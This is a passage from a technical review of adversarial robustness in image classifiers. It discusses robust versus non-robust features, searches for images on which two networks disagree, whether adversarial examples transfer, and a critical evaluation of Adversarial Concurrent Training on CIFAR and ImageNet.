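The feature account of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness would also explain the gap between the two boundaries. Here a feature is a number that a network computes from an image, such as the output of one unit in its second-to-last layer. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, take their definitions from earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and positive constants ρ and γ:

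- A feature f is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, which means that it is correlated with the label.
- It is robust if E[min over δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ, which means that it stays correlated with the label under the worst perturbation within the budget.
- It is non-robust if it is useful but not robust.

If only F relies on non-robust features, a perturbation that targets them should change F's output a great deal and G's very little.

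Springer and colleagues built test images that isolate the features one network uses. They altered a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image until the network's second-to-last layer responded to it much as it did to another image, then gave the altered image the other image's label. Only features that the network uses should now match the label. The table shows the accuracy of four networks on these images; guessing would give 10%.

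| Network tested | Ordinary test images | Images with a standard network's features | Images with a robust network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Robust | 86.5% | 9.9% | 86.5% |
| Trained to use only non-robust features | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.4% |
| Same, with robust features pointing to a wrong class | 21.9% | 31.8% | 14.3% |

The robust network does no better than guessing on images with a standard network's features, while another standard network classifies 58.3% of them correctly, so the two must give different labels to at least 48% of these images. This is direct evidence that a standard network responds to patterns that a robust one does not. The gap was much smaller on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the standard network scored 51.9% and the robust one 44.1%. No perturbation budget limited the changes to the images, so they may also be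 larger than an attack could make.

The last two rows complicate the explanation. To train a network on non-robust features alone, Springer and colleagues gave each training image a random new label and perturbed the image until a standard network predicted that label. The robust features still matched the original class, so they should have been useless for learning the new labels. But the network trained this way scored 23.4% on images that contain only robust features, where it would have been guessing if robust and non-robust features were separate.

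One possible reason is that the perturbations also slightly changed the robust features. In the last row, each original class always received the same wrong label, so relying on robust features would reduce accuracy. The network still scored 14.3%, and it scored 24.4% on the nine-class ImageNet, where random guessing gives 11.1%.

Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the same patterns that robust features detect. For example, a robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. The effect on CIFAR-10 is only a few points above chance in the stricter test, so some non-robust features may still be unrelated quirks of the dataset. But where the two kinds of feature are entangled, a perturbation that fools F also alters part of what G relies on, though not enough to change G's prediction,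 and a larger perturbation could change both networks' predictions.

### Searching for realistic images that split two networks

Software engineers often test programs by running several versions on the same input and comparing the results, which they call differential testing. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied this to neural networks. Their search starts from an image that all the networks assign to the same class c, picks one network j at random, and maximises

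Σ over k ≠ j of F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·n(x)

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first term keeps the other networks confident in c, while the second pushes network j away from it. In the third, n(x) is the output of a neuron that earlier test images have not activated, which makes the search try more varied images. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The search follows the gradient until network j gives a different label from the others.

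Pei and colleagues restricted the kind of change instead of using a small ε. The search could brighten or darken the whole image, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that resemble dirt on a lens. A lighting change can be far larger than 8/255, but it moves every pixel value by the same amount, so the images it can produce from a given starting image all lie on a single line through the space of images.

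Even so, lighting changes were enough to find many disagreements. For each network tested, the search used 2,000 starting images:

| Task | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car from camera images | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 827 to 1,968 |

These were conventionally trained networks of similar accuracy, so a region of disagreement does not require one network to be robust.

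The search took longer when the networks were more alike. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with variants of it. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, the search took an average of 257 steps to find a disagreement. When they differed by 100 images, it took an average of 616, and when they differed by one image, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

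They also retrained three digit classifiers after adding 100 of the images they had found, labelled by a majority vote of the networks. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or ordinary adversarial images. The classifiers started at 98.3% to 99.0%, so the larger gains cannot be improvements on those scores. The comparison measured ordinary accuracy, so it is not evidence that training on disagreements improves robustness. The labelling method also would not work for one standard and one robust network, because two networks that disagree have no majority. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) point out in *Testing Deep Learning Models* that differential testing alone cannot identify the faulty network.

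Changing pixels directly can produce images that would never occur in practice. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) instead searches among the images a generative model can produce. Such a model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image that resembles its training data. The search changes the latent vector, so most of the results look plausible. Kang et al. used this search to find images that two classifiers of house numbers from street photographs labelled differently, but they published only example images for this test and called the results far from conclusive.

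In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a larger scale, using four pairs of standard networks for handwritten digits and four for CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair differed in architecture, training data, optimiser or training settings, and their accuracies were within 3.7 points of each other. Even without a search for disagreements, each CIFAR-10 pair disagreed on between 618 and 1,993 of the 10,000 test images.

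The search combines and mutates latent vectors, favouring images that differ from those already found and that widen the gap between the two networks' outputs. It adds 1 to the distance between outputs whenever the labels differ, to favour different labels and not just different confidence. In one hour, it found 4,161 to 8,191 images on which the networks disagreed per digit pair, and 61,854 to 80,952 per CIFAR-10 pair.

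These totals do not measure the size of the region, because many of the images can be near-copies of one another. Without a reward for variety, the search on one pair of CIFAR-10 networks found 109,146 images instead of 80,700, but they were much more alike.

Three people looked at random samples of the images without knowing which method had produced them. An image counted as valid if at least two of them judged that it clearly belonged to one class. Between 80% and 91% of the digit images were valid, as were 71% and 78% of the images for the two CIFAR-10 pairs checked. Standard networks therefore disagree on many images that people can recognise, not just on noise.

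### Images built from noise

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, included robust networks and removed the limits on the search altogether. Each search started from random noise and tried to make network A see one class, a, and network B see another, b. It maximised the smallest of four numbers:

min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

This score is high only if each network is confident in its own class and rejects the other's. Images that scored at least 0.75 were kept.

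The study compared nine models on handwritten digits and seven on CIFAR-10, with two adversarially trained networks in each set. Ninety people rated how likely each image was to contain each class. Thirty of them saw 720 synthesised digits and 100 real ones. The other sixty, split into two groups, each saw 420 synthesised CIFAR-10 images and 60 real ones. A model's score was the correlation between its ratings and people's.

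Images that two standard networks classified differently usually looked meaningless to people, so both labels were wrong. When one of the networks was adversarially trained, recognisable objects began to appear in the images. On handwritten digits, this happened when that network was trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and people tended to agree with its label. Objects were easier to recognise on CIFAR-10.

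The feature account is a likely explanation. A robust network becomes confident in a class only when it is shown large, stable patterns, which people can often see, while faint patterns are enough to control a standard network's answer.

Over all the CIFAR-10 images, both adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the standard networks did, and only a model that also learned what images in general look like did better. On the real CIFAR-10 images alone, however, a standard network did best. The advantage of adversarial training was less consistent on digits, where the network trained with a maximum-norm budget, the type used in most robustness tests, was in the weaker group.

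These experiments cover a different part of the region than an attack with a budget of 8/255 does. An attack starts from a recognisable photograph and can barely change its appearance, while a search from noise can end far from any photograph, where there may be no correct answer. So the finding that two standard networks are often both wrong on such images does not carry over to small perturbations of real images.

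### Recent comparisons of robust and standard networks

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure the region where a robust and a standard image classifier disagree. Recent work on closely related questions compares the networks' internal responses instead of their output labels.

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) looks for small image changes to which networks are unequally sensitive. It measures sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix I, which describes how strongly a network's response changes as the image changes in each direction. A network's sensitivity to a small distortion u is √(uᵀIu). To compare two networks, A and B, the method finds one distortion that maximises the ratio of A's sensitivity to B's and another that minimises it.

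The method chooses the same distortions even if all of one network's sensitivities are multiplied by a constant, so a standard network's greater overall sensitivity cannot dominate the result, although it can in a same-input search. Feather and colleagues applied the method to standard networks and their adversarially trained versions, and found distortions that distinguish the two. But a difference in sensitivity at one image does not show that the image is near either network's decision boundary.

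In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) used a standard and a robust network, both trained to recognise spoken words, to predict activity in the part of the human brain that processes sound. On natural sounds, the two sets of predictions were so similar that brain scans could not show which network was better. The researchers then synthesised sounds for which the predictions were as unrelated as possible and played them to six new people. The robust network's predictions remained accurate, while the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero, so the difference became clear only away from natural data, as it had with the synthesised images.

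## Do these examples carry over to other networks?

An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a network other than the one the attacker built it on. For an example built on two networks, this can mean that it fools a third network, or that it makes another standard network and another robust one disagree as the original two did. Transfer is different from whether a network trained on such examples resists attacks built on a different network, which is a property of the trained network rather than of the examples.

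When a standard network is paired with a robust one, the only direct evidence is for this resistance, which Arani and colleagues measured in a 2020 paper. Researchers have also tested whether disagreement examples fool a third network or make a new pair of networks disagree, but only with examples from two standard networks or from a network and a near-copy of it.

### What the search selects for

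Lee and Chung use transfer between the two networks of a pair to weight training images in distillation. A search for images that fool F but not G, however, selects against such transfer, because it rewards a rise in F's loss and penalises a rise in G's. A change that raises both losses equally gains nothing. The objective includes no other network, so the images' effect on a third network depends on what it has in common with F and G.

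In the linear example, G scores x₁, F scores x₁ + 3x₂, and the altered image (0.25, −0.15) fools F but not G. Suppose another standard network scores x₁ + 2x₂. It classifies the clean image correctly, with a score of 0.7, but misclassifies the altered one, with a score of −0.05, because it relies on the same weak feature as F. A second robust network that scores x₁ + 0.2x₂ barely uses that feature and classifies the altered image correctly, with a score of 0.22. The two new networks therefore disagree on the image, as F and G do. A standard network that relied on a different weak feature, x₃, would still classify the image correctly, since changing x₃ affects neither F's score nor G's and so doesn't help the search.

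A search for the greatest KL divergence may not find a mistake that could transfer to other networks. In this example, it ends at (0.25, 0.35), which all of these networks classify correctly.

An adversarial example is more likely to carry over to other trained networks if its perturbation exploits a feature of the data rather than a quirk of one network's weights. By Crawford and colleagues' measure, attacks on a standard network at 8/255 rarely rely on such quirks, so an example that fools a standard F but not a robust G should often fool other standard networks. Attacks on a robust network rely on quirks far more often, so examples that fool G but not F are less likely to carry over. If F and G are both standard, the features they share cancel, and the search has to use their differences, which may be little more than quirks.

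Theoretical results do not settle whether adversarial examples carry over to other networks. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a task on which they do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so vulnerable classifiers need not share their mistakes. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) supports transfer for data that a generative model produces. It proves a lower bound on the probability that a small perturbation fools one classifier, and shows that the bound for fooling two at once is lower by only 2δ, where the two disagree on at most a fraction δ of the data. For two accurate standard networks, δ is small. The standard and adversarially trained networks that Li and colleagues tested disagree on at least 12.78% of clean images, so for them the bound would drop by more than 25 percentage points. The theorem also guarantees only that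 shared perturbations exist, and a search that rewards fooling one network but not the other favors perturbations that are not shared.

### Tests on third networks and new pairs

In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test on a third network. They trained five classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in their random starting weights. They then altered 25 images of a zero to fool one classifier but not another. A third classifier's confidence in the correct answer averaged 0.778 on these selective attacks and 0.843 on ordinary attacks on one classifier. The selective attacks thus affected the third classifier slightly more, although the cancellation of shared features suggests they should affect it less.

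This result is weak evidence because it covers only 25 images of a single digit, and average confidence does not show how often the third classifier was wrong. The attack also looked for the smallest perturbation that worked, with no fixed limit on size. Requiring it not to fool a second classifier can only raise that minimum, so the selective images may simply contain larger changes. Khan and colleagues suspect instead that their searches ended well before reaching the smallest perturbations. In a further test with four classifiers, they were able to fool every possible subset without fooling the rest. The more classifiers an image fooled, the less confident a fifth one was in the correct answer.

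*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) studies two networks that are much more alike: an ordinary image classifier and its quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that it can run on a phone. Even without an attack, the two gave different results on 6% to 8% of images. An ordinary attack on the quantised network often fooled the original too, so it fooled only the quantised network on just 30% to 51% of images. A differential attack, which takes both networks into account, fooled only the quantised network on 92% to 97%. Its overall success rate against the quantised network was almost as high as the ordinary attack's. A differential attack can therefore suppress transfer between two networks even when they share nearly all their features.

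Hao and colleagues also built examples on stand-ins for both networks and tested them on the real pair. The examples made the real networks disagree as intended on 30% to 77% of images, depending on the architecture. This is evidence that the examples transfer to a new pair, but it is an easy case because the stand-ins imitated the real networks. Both kinds of attack caused this disagreement less often when the original network was adversarially trained.

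Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, went further and searched for examples that separate two whole groups of networks. They wanted to detect stolen classifiers. Someone who trains a network on another classifier's answers makes a copy of it, while a network trained on the true labels is independent. An example is conferrable if copies repeat the source network's mistake and independent networks do not. For an image x and a wrong class t, the score is

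Confer(x, t) = T_copies(x, t) · (1 − T_independent(x, t))

where T is the share of networks in the group that assign x to t. The score is also the probability that a randomly chosen copy makes the mistake and a randomly chosen independent network does not, so it directly measures transfer to a new pair.

The search used 18 copies and 18 independent networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. On those 36 networks the scores were almost perfect, but they were much lower on networks that the search had not used:

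| Perturbation budget | Copies that repeat the mistake | Independent networks that repeat it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (about 2.6/255) | 85% | 42% | 0.49 |
| 0.15 (about 38/255) | 98% | 75% | 0.24 |

With a larger budget, the examples transferred to every network, so they no longer split pairs. Even with the small budget, only about half of new pairs split as intended. A disagreement search on a single pair has much less to generalise from than one on 36 networks, so its examples may be even more specific to that pair.

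The copies and the independent networks were all standard. When Lukas and colleagues used adversarial training to make the copies instead, the copies repeated the mistake only 15% of the time at a budget of 0.025 (about 6.4/255), compared with 10% for guessing. So a standard network's mistakes barely carried over to a robust network, even one trained on its answers.

### Attacks built on a different network

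Arani and colleagues measured how well three robust ResNet-18 networks resisted attacks built on one another and on a standard network. They used 20-step PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, not disagreement examples. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified.

| Network attacked | No attack | Built on a standard network | Built on the PGD-trained network | Built on the TRADES network | Built on the concurrently trained network |
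|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 14.89% | 15.93% | 49.50% | 35.88% | 35.34% |
| TRADES | 16.51% | 18.23% | 35.84% | 46.49% | 37.11% |
| Adversarial Concurrent Training | 15.67% | 16.93% | 33.65% | 35.14% | 44.04% |

Attacks built on the standard network succeeded 16% to 18% of the time, only one to two points above the networks' error rates without an attack. Attacks passed between differently trained robust networks succeeded 34% to 37% of the time. They added 18 to 21 points of error, which is 59% to 69% of what a direct attack adds. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that somewhat more than a third of successful attacks on a robust network depend on quirks of that network, although the two studies measured different things.

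Concurrent training brought a small advantage at most. Under attacks built on the PGD-trained network, the concurrently trained network's error rate was 2.2 points lower than the TRADES network's, but it was already 0.8 points lower on clean images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its lead over TRADES was 3.6 points under the same attacks and 4.7 points without any attack, so the lead there came from clean accuracy rather than better resistance to transferred attacks.

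Two studies from 2025 repeated such tests on many more networks, again without disagreement examples. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 published networks, with and without defences. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet, then attacked large networks with perturbations built on small ones. The table gives average error rates. The first two columns of results come from Fenaux and colleagues. The ranges are there because they built attacks on three defended networks per dataset. The last column comes from Awad and colleagues.

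| Attack built on | Network attacked | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 77.4% | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Robust | Standard | 20.7–28.2% | 29.6–32.4% | 73.4% |
| Standard | Robust | 14.8% | 30.0% | 51.9% |
| Robust | Robust | 19.4–21.3% | 31.8–32.7% | 86.8% |

Both studies confirm the 2020 finding that an attack on a robust network works better if it was built on another robust network. The averages in the first two columns understate the effect because some of the nine attacks hardly transfer. The robust CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 12.3% of images without an attack. The attack that transferred best between robust networks raised this by 3.4 percentage points when built on standard networks and by up to 17.2 points when built on a robust one. Among robust source networks, the degree of robustness made little difference.

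The studies conflict on attacks against standard networks. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks built on standard networks transfer much better than those built on robust ones, while Awad and colleagues found robust networks slightly better, as Springer and colleagues had in 2021. The perturbation budget probably explains much of this difference. At 4/255 or 8/255, a perturbation often fails to fool even the robust network it was built on, so there is little adversarial effect to transfer. Awad and colleagues attacked at 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in their adversarial training. Their robust networks had only 3% to 13% accuracy under PGD at 5/255, so they had hardly any robustness left at 16/255. Their results therefore do not show how well attacks transfer from a robust network within the budget it was trained for.

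### How alike robust networks are

Awad and colleagues attribute the strong transfer between robust networks to shared features. In the examples they inspected, a robust network based its answer on the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while a standard network with the same architecture relied more on feather texture and background. On this explanation, different robust networks would respond to the same parts of an object, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts would affect all of them.

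Earlier comparisons of networks' internal responses support this. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tested which changes to a CIFAR-10 image leave two networks' responses the same. Related architectures had much in common when trained the same way, but less when one had standard training and the other adversarial training. Even different architectures became alike when both were adversarially trained. Architecture matters a good deal for standard networks, however. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured the similarity of 69 architectures by how well attacks transferred between them, and found that changing the architecture affected similarity more than changing the starting weights or training settings.

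*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) made the strongest claim, that robust networks tend towards the same internal representations whatever their architecture. If this held fully, an example that fooled one robust network would fool nearly all of them, and a new robust network could replace G in any pair. The paper also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and standard networks.

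Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retested the claim and found that it only partly holds. On ImageNet, the networks' internal representations grew more alike with robustness by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they did so by only one. However, more robust networks agreed less often about the class of ordinary images.

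The disagreement seems to arise in the final layer, which turns the internal representation into a class. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced and retrained only that layer in robust ImageNet networks, most pairs agreed more often than the original robust or standard networks did, though the retrained networks lost some accuracy and robustness. Robust networks can therefore share the features that an attack exploits and still place their decision boundaries differently. A new robust network may classify an image that lies between the boundaries of F and G differently from G, even if it responds to the same features as G.

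## What happens when a robust and a standard network are trained together?

Adversarial Concurrent Training, which Arani and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2020, trains two networks side by side from scratch, each learning partly from the other's outputs. After training, the method keeps the robust network, G, and discards the standard network, F, which is used only to help train G. G therefore takes no more computation to run than a classifier from ordinary adversarial training.

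### The case for two networks

Ordinary adversarial training trains the network only on perturbed images. The network gets no signal that a perturbed image and a clean one are versions of the same picture, and the loss doesn't directly reward accuracy on clean images. Arani and colleagues add that such a network can rely on a few highly predictive features and ignore the rest of what defines a class.

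TRADES puts the clean image back into the loss, but it trains one network to be both accurate and robust. If the two goals require different features, that network may end up with a poor compromise. Arani and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for each goal and added a term to each loss that penalizes differences between the two networks' outputs.

### One training step

The two losses mirror each other:

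L_G = (1−α)·CE(G(x+δ), y) + α·KL(F(x) ‖ G(x+δ))

L_F = (1−α)·CE(F(x), y) + α·KL(G(x+δ) ‖ F(x))

The weight α sets how much each network learns from the other instead of from the correct label. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Search for the perturbation δ that maximises L_G, using ten steps of PGD.
2. Run G on the perturbed images and F on the clean ones, and compute both losses.
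3. Update G's weights to lower L_G and F's weights to lower L_F.

F trains only on clean images and G only on perturbed ones. G learns about the clean image only through F's probabilities for it. By the mixed-label identity, the search in the first step is an attack on G with a slightly softened label.

The second network adds little to the training time. F's output on the clean image stays the same throughout the search, so F needs only one forward and one backward pass per batch. Ordinary adversarial training already makes about eleven of each through G, ten for the attack and one for the update. The larger drawback is the extra memory the second network needs.

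### What the networks teach each other

The mixed-label identity also describes the training targets. Apart from a constant, each loss is a cross-entropy against a blend of the correct label and the other network's output:

target for G: (1−α)·y + α·F(x)

target for F: (1−α)·y + α·G(x+δ)

Arani and colleagues call F a noise-free reference because it takes only clean images as input, which it usually classifies correctly. But the attack still affects F indirectly through its training targets. With α at 0.9, the value they used on CIFAR-10, G's output on an attacked image makes up nine-tenths of F's target.

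Suppose that under attack G can give the correct class a probability of only 50%. F's target for that class is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, even if F could be almost certain on its own. If F reaches 55%, G's next target is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 59.5%. Both networks are thus trained on soft labels for images that are hard to defend, while the target stays close to 100% for images that are easy to defend. This may well be useful, but F is then no longer strictly a standard network.

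The paper also argues that the networks will not converge to a consensus. If they did, each would be training on its own predictions. The paper attributes the lack of consensus to the combination of updating on regions where the networks disagree and giving them separate tasks. The trained networks do remain very different. With α at 0.9, F classifies 10.85% of images correctly under attack, and G classifies 55.12% correctly.

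This does not require separate tasks, however. Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Adversarial Training*, trained two robust networks on the same task from different random starting weights, each learning from the other. The two networks kept different weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, a 100-step PGD attack built on one ResNet-18 left the other with 63% to 64% accuracy, while direct attacks left each with 56% to 57%.

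### How much to learn from the other network

Arani and colleagues trained ResNet-18 pairs on CIFAR-10 with six values of α. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| α | F, clean | F, robust | G, clean | G, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.29% | 3.57% | 85.94% | 48.93% |
| 0.3 | 95.31% | 3.81% | 86.13% | 49.40% |
| 0.5 | 94.88% | 2.90% | 86.33% | 50.62% |
| 0.7 | 94.42% | 3.36% | 86.24% | 51.37% |
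| 0.9 | 90.12% | 10.85% | 84.87% | 55.12% |
| 1.0 | 10.00% | 0.00% | 10.00% | 0.00% |

Up to 0.7, G gains 2.4 points of robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy. From 0.7 to 0.9, G gains another 3.8 points of robust accuracy but loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy, and F loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy. At 0.9, F also becomes slightly robust even though it was never trained on perturbed images, as one would expect if it is copying G.

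The row for 0.1 is close to a control, because G then learns almost entirely from the correct labels. Learning mostly from F raises robust accuracy by 6.2 points over that row. But α changes the label used in both the search and training, so the table cannot show which change made G more robust.

At 1.0 the correct labels disappear from both losses, and both networks end up guessing. The targets explain why. If each network matched its target perfectly, then

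F = (1−α)·y + α·G and G = (1−α)·y + α·F

Subtracting one equation from the other gives F = G, and substituting that back gives (1−α)·F = (1−α)·y. For any α below 1, both outputs must equal the correct label. At α = 1, the equation becomes 0 = 0, and any shared output satisfies it. The easiest solution is to give every image the same probabilities. Both losses are then zero, and the search finds no adversarial examples because perturbations don't change a constant output.

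A network that always guesses the same class scores 10% on ten equally common classes, which matches the clean accuracy in the last row. It should also score 10% under attack, since no perturbation can change its guess. Accuracy under attack was instead 0.00%, which suggests that the outputs were only nearly constant. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can exploit even tiny differences between outputs.

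Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, observed the same collapse in two robust networks that learned only from each other. They attributed it to the lack of supervision, and a weight of just 5% on each network's own training loss, which includes the correct labels, prevented it. The labels therefore account for most of the effect that Arani and colleagues credit to disagreement. At α = 1, Arani and colleagues still searched for the greatest divergence from F, but this did not stop the two networks from agreeing on uninformative outputs.

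### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For the main comparison, Arani and colleagues set ε to 0.031, just under 8/255, and α to 0.9. They trained every network three times from different random seeds and tested it with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. The table gives the averages.

| Network and dataset | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.11% | 50.53% | 47.51% |
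| | TRADES | 83.49% | 53.79% | 52.12% |
| | Concurrent | 84.33% | 55.83% | 53.62% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 87.26% | 49.76% | 46.77% |
| | TRADES | 86.36% | 53.52% | 50.63% |
| | Concurrent | 87.58% | 54.94% | 50.44% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 58.36% | 24.48% | 23.02% |
| | TRADES | 56.91% | 28.88% | 27.96% |
| | Concurrent | 61.56% | 31.14% | 29.71% |
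| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 60.77% | 24.92% | 23.46% |
| | TRADES | 58.10% | 28.49% | 27.44% |
| | Concurrent | 60.72% | 28.74% | 27.26% |

On ResNet-18, concurrent training beats TRADES on every measure. Its accuracy under the 1,000-step attack is 1.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points higher on CIFAR-100, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 4.7 points higher. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, the two methods are within 0.2 points of each other in robustness on both datasets, which is about the variation between seeds. Concurrent training still has higher clean accuracy on that network, by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100.

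With concurrent training, the WideResNet is less robust than the ResNet-18 on both datasets and less accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images, although a larger network should benefit more from adversarial training. The WideResNet is also less robust with TRADES, but the drop is smaller. With adversarial training, it is slightly less robust than the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and slightly more robust on CIFAR-100. The paper does not explain the lower robustness, but overfitting is a plausible cause.

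The 1.5-point lead on CIFAR-10 is also small enough for training details to matter. With apparently the same settings, including α at 0.9, the pairs in the earlier table averaged 55.12% under 20-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 1.07 points, while those in the main comparison averaged 55.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points.

Concurrent training also ran for 200 passes through the data, while the other two methods used the schedule from the original TRADES experiments. Networks often lose robustness late in adversarial training, so results depend on which weights are tested. In Liu, Kuang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 51.76% under 20-step PGD at its best point and 43.56% at the end of training. Arani and colleagues do not state which point they tested. Still, their schedule does not seem to have favoured concurrent training, which scored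 48.93% with α at 0.1, below the adversarial training baseline's 50.53%.

### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet test used ResNet-50, an α of 0.5 and a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Concurrent training reached 68.20% accuracy on clean images and 44.29% under a 100-step PGD attack. Adversarial training under the same setup reached 65.70% and 42.36%. Free adversarial training, a faster variant that reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update, reached 64.45% and 43.40%.

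Gains of 2.5 points in clean accuracy and 1.9 in robustness on a much harder dataset are encouraging, but the comparison omits TRADES, the stronger competing method on CIFAR-10, and does not report variation between seeds. The perturbations tested are also too small to provide much evidence about robustness at 8/255.

### Could weak attacks explain the gains?

Arani and colleagues checked for gradient masking in two ways. First, if a defence hides its gradients, attacks transferred from another network may work better than direct ones. In their transfer tests, direct attacks on the concurrently trained ResNet-18 were the most successful, so it passed this check. Second, a large enough perturbation should defeat any network. Accuracy under 100-step PGD fell steadily from 81.47% at a perturbation limit of 1/255 to 42.98% at 10/255 and 11.18% at 20/255, and it reached zero at 100/255.

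These checks can detect a defence whose robustness is mostly illusory, but they would miss an overestimate of a few points, which would be enough to erase the lead over TRADES. The lead also depends on the maximum perturbation size. At 10/255 the two methods were almost level, with TRADES scoring 42.51%, and at 15/255 TRADES was ahead by 23.35% to 22.45%.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had released five months earlier, would have been a better test. Arani and colleagues used only attacks that follow gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes a random search.

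The concurrently trained ResNet-18 would have about 52% accuracy under AutoAttack if its accuracy dropped about as much as that of other ResNet-18 networks. In Liu, Kuang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 51.76% under 20-step PGD and 47.55% under AutoAttack, while one trained with TRADES scored 52.63% and 49.21%. The 52% figure is an extrapolation, and nobody appears to have published the measurement.

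There is more reason to doubt the WideResNet-28-10 results. On CIFAR-10, going from 20 to 1,000 steps of PGD lowered its accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 2.9 for TRADES, so the 20-step attack overstated its robustness more. The search for the smallest successful perturbation gave an average of 14.3/255 for this network and 12.0/255 for TRADES, although the two are equally robust under 1,000-step PGD. The higher average could come from a minority of images with very distant boundaries, or from an attack that follows this network's gradients less well.

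### Weight norms, compression and entropy

Arani and colleagues also looked for signs that concurrent training produces a simpler network. They first measured the Frobenius norm of each layer's weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In ResNet-18, the norm was considerably lower in every layer after concurrent training than after adversarial training or TRADES. They call this preliminary evidence of lower complexity, but it is weak because ResNet-18 rescales the output of each convolutional layer (batch normalisation), so one can shrink most of its weights without changing its answers. The norm also depends on how long training lasts, and the training schedules differed.

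The compression test measures how much detail about individual images a network's internal representation retains. Arani and colleagues froze the representation and trained a small new network on top of it to reproduce random binary labels, for which guessing gives 50% accuracy. The new network can reproduce the labels only if the representation keeps many images distinguishable.

| Source of the frozen representation | Accuracy on random labels |
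|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.71% |
| Adversarial training | 75.47% |
| TRADES | 68.71% |
| Concurrent training, F | 54.41% |
| Concurrent training, G | 53.93% |

Adversarial training leaves a great deal of detail about individual images in the representation, while concurrent training leaves almost none. Arani and colleagues connect this to work that links compression to better generalisation. But soft targets alone can draw the representations of images in a class together, and the test does not include a network trained on soft targets from another source, so it cannot show that the standard network is responsible for the loss of detail.

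The third measurement was the entropy of the output, averaged over the CIFAR-10 training images. It was 0.42 after adversarial training, 1.68 after TRADES and 1.80 after concurrent training. With natural logarithms, a network that gave the correct class 93% and spread the rest evenly over the other nine would have an entropy of about 0.41, and one that gave the correct class 50% and spread the rest the same way would have an entropy of 1.79. The concurrently trained network's predictions are therefore very uncertain even on images it was trained on, as the soft targets in the earlier example suggest.

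The high entropy makes gradient masking through overconfidence unlikely. Arani and colleagues take it as a sign of a flatter minimum, where small weight changes barely affect the loss. They did not measure flatness directly, though, and TRADES produces nearly the same entropy without a second network.

### A comparison by other researchers

Liu, Lau and colleagues seem to have made the only outside comparison. They object to pairing a robust network with a standard one because the two learn different features, so pulling the robust network towards the standard one may make it less robust. Their alternative keeps almost the same losses but makes both networks robust.

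Part of their comparison is not new evidence. Their figures for concurrent training on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 are identical to those in the original paper. Their ResNet-18 figures for CIFAR-100 repeat the original results for WideResNet-28-10, apparently by mistake, and so understate its robustness by more than two points. The results for WideResNet-34-10, a larger network that Arani and colleagues did not test, are new:

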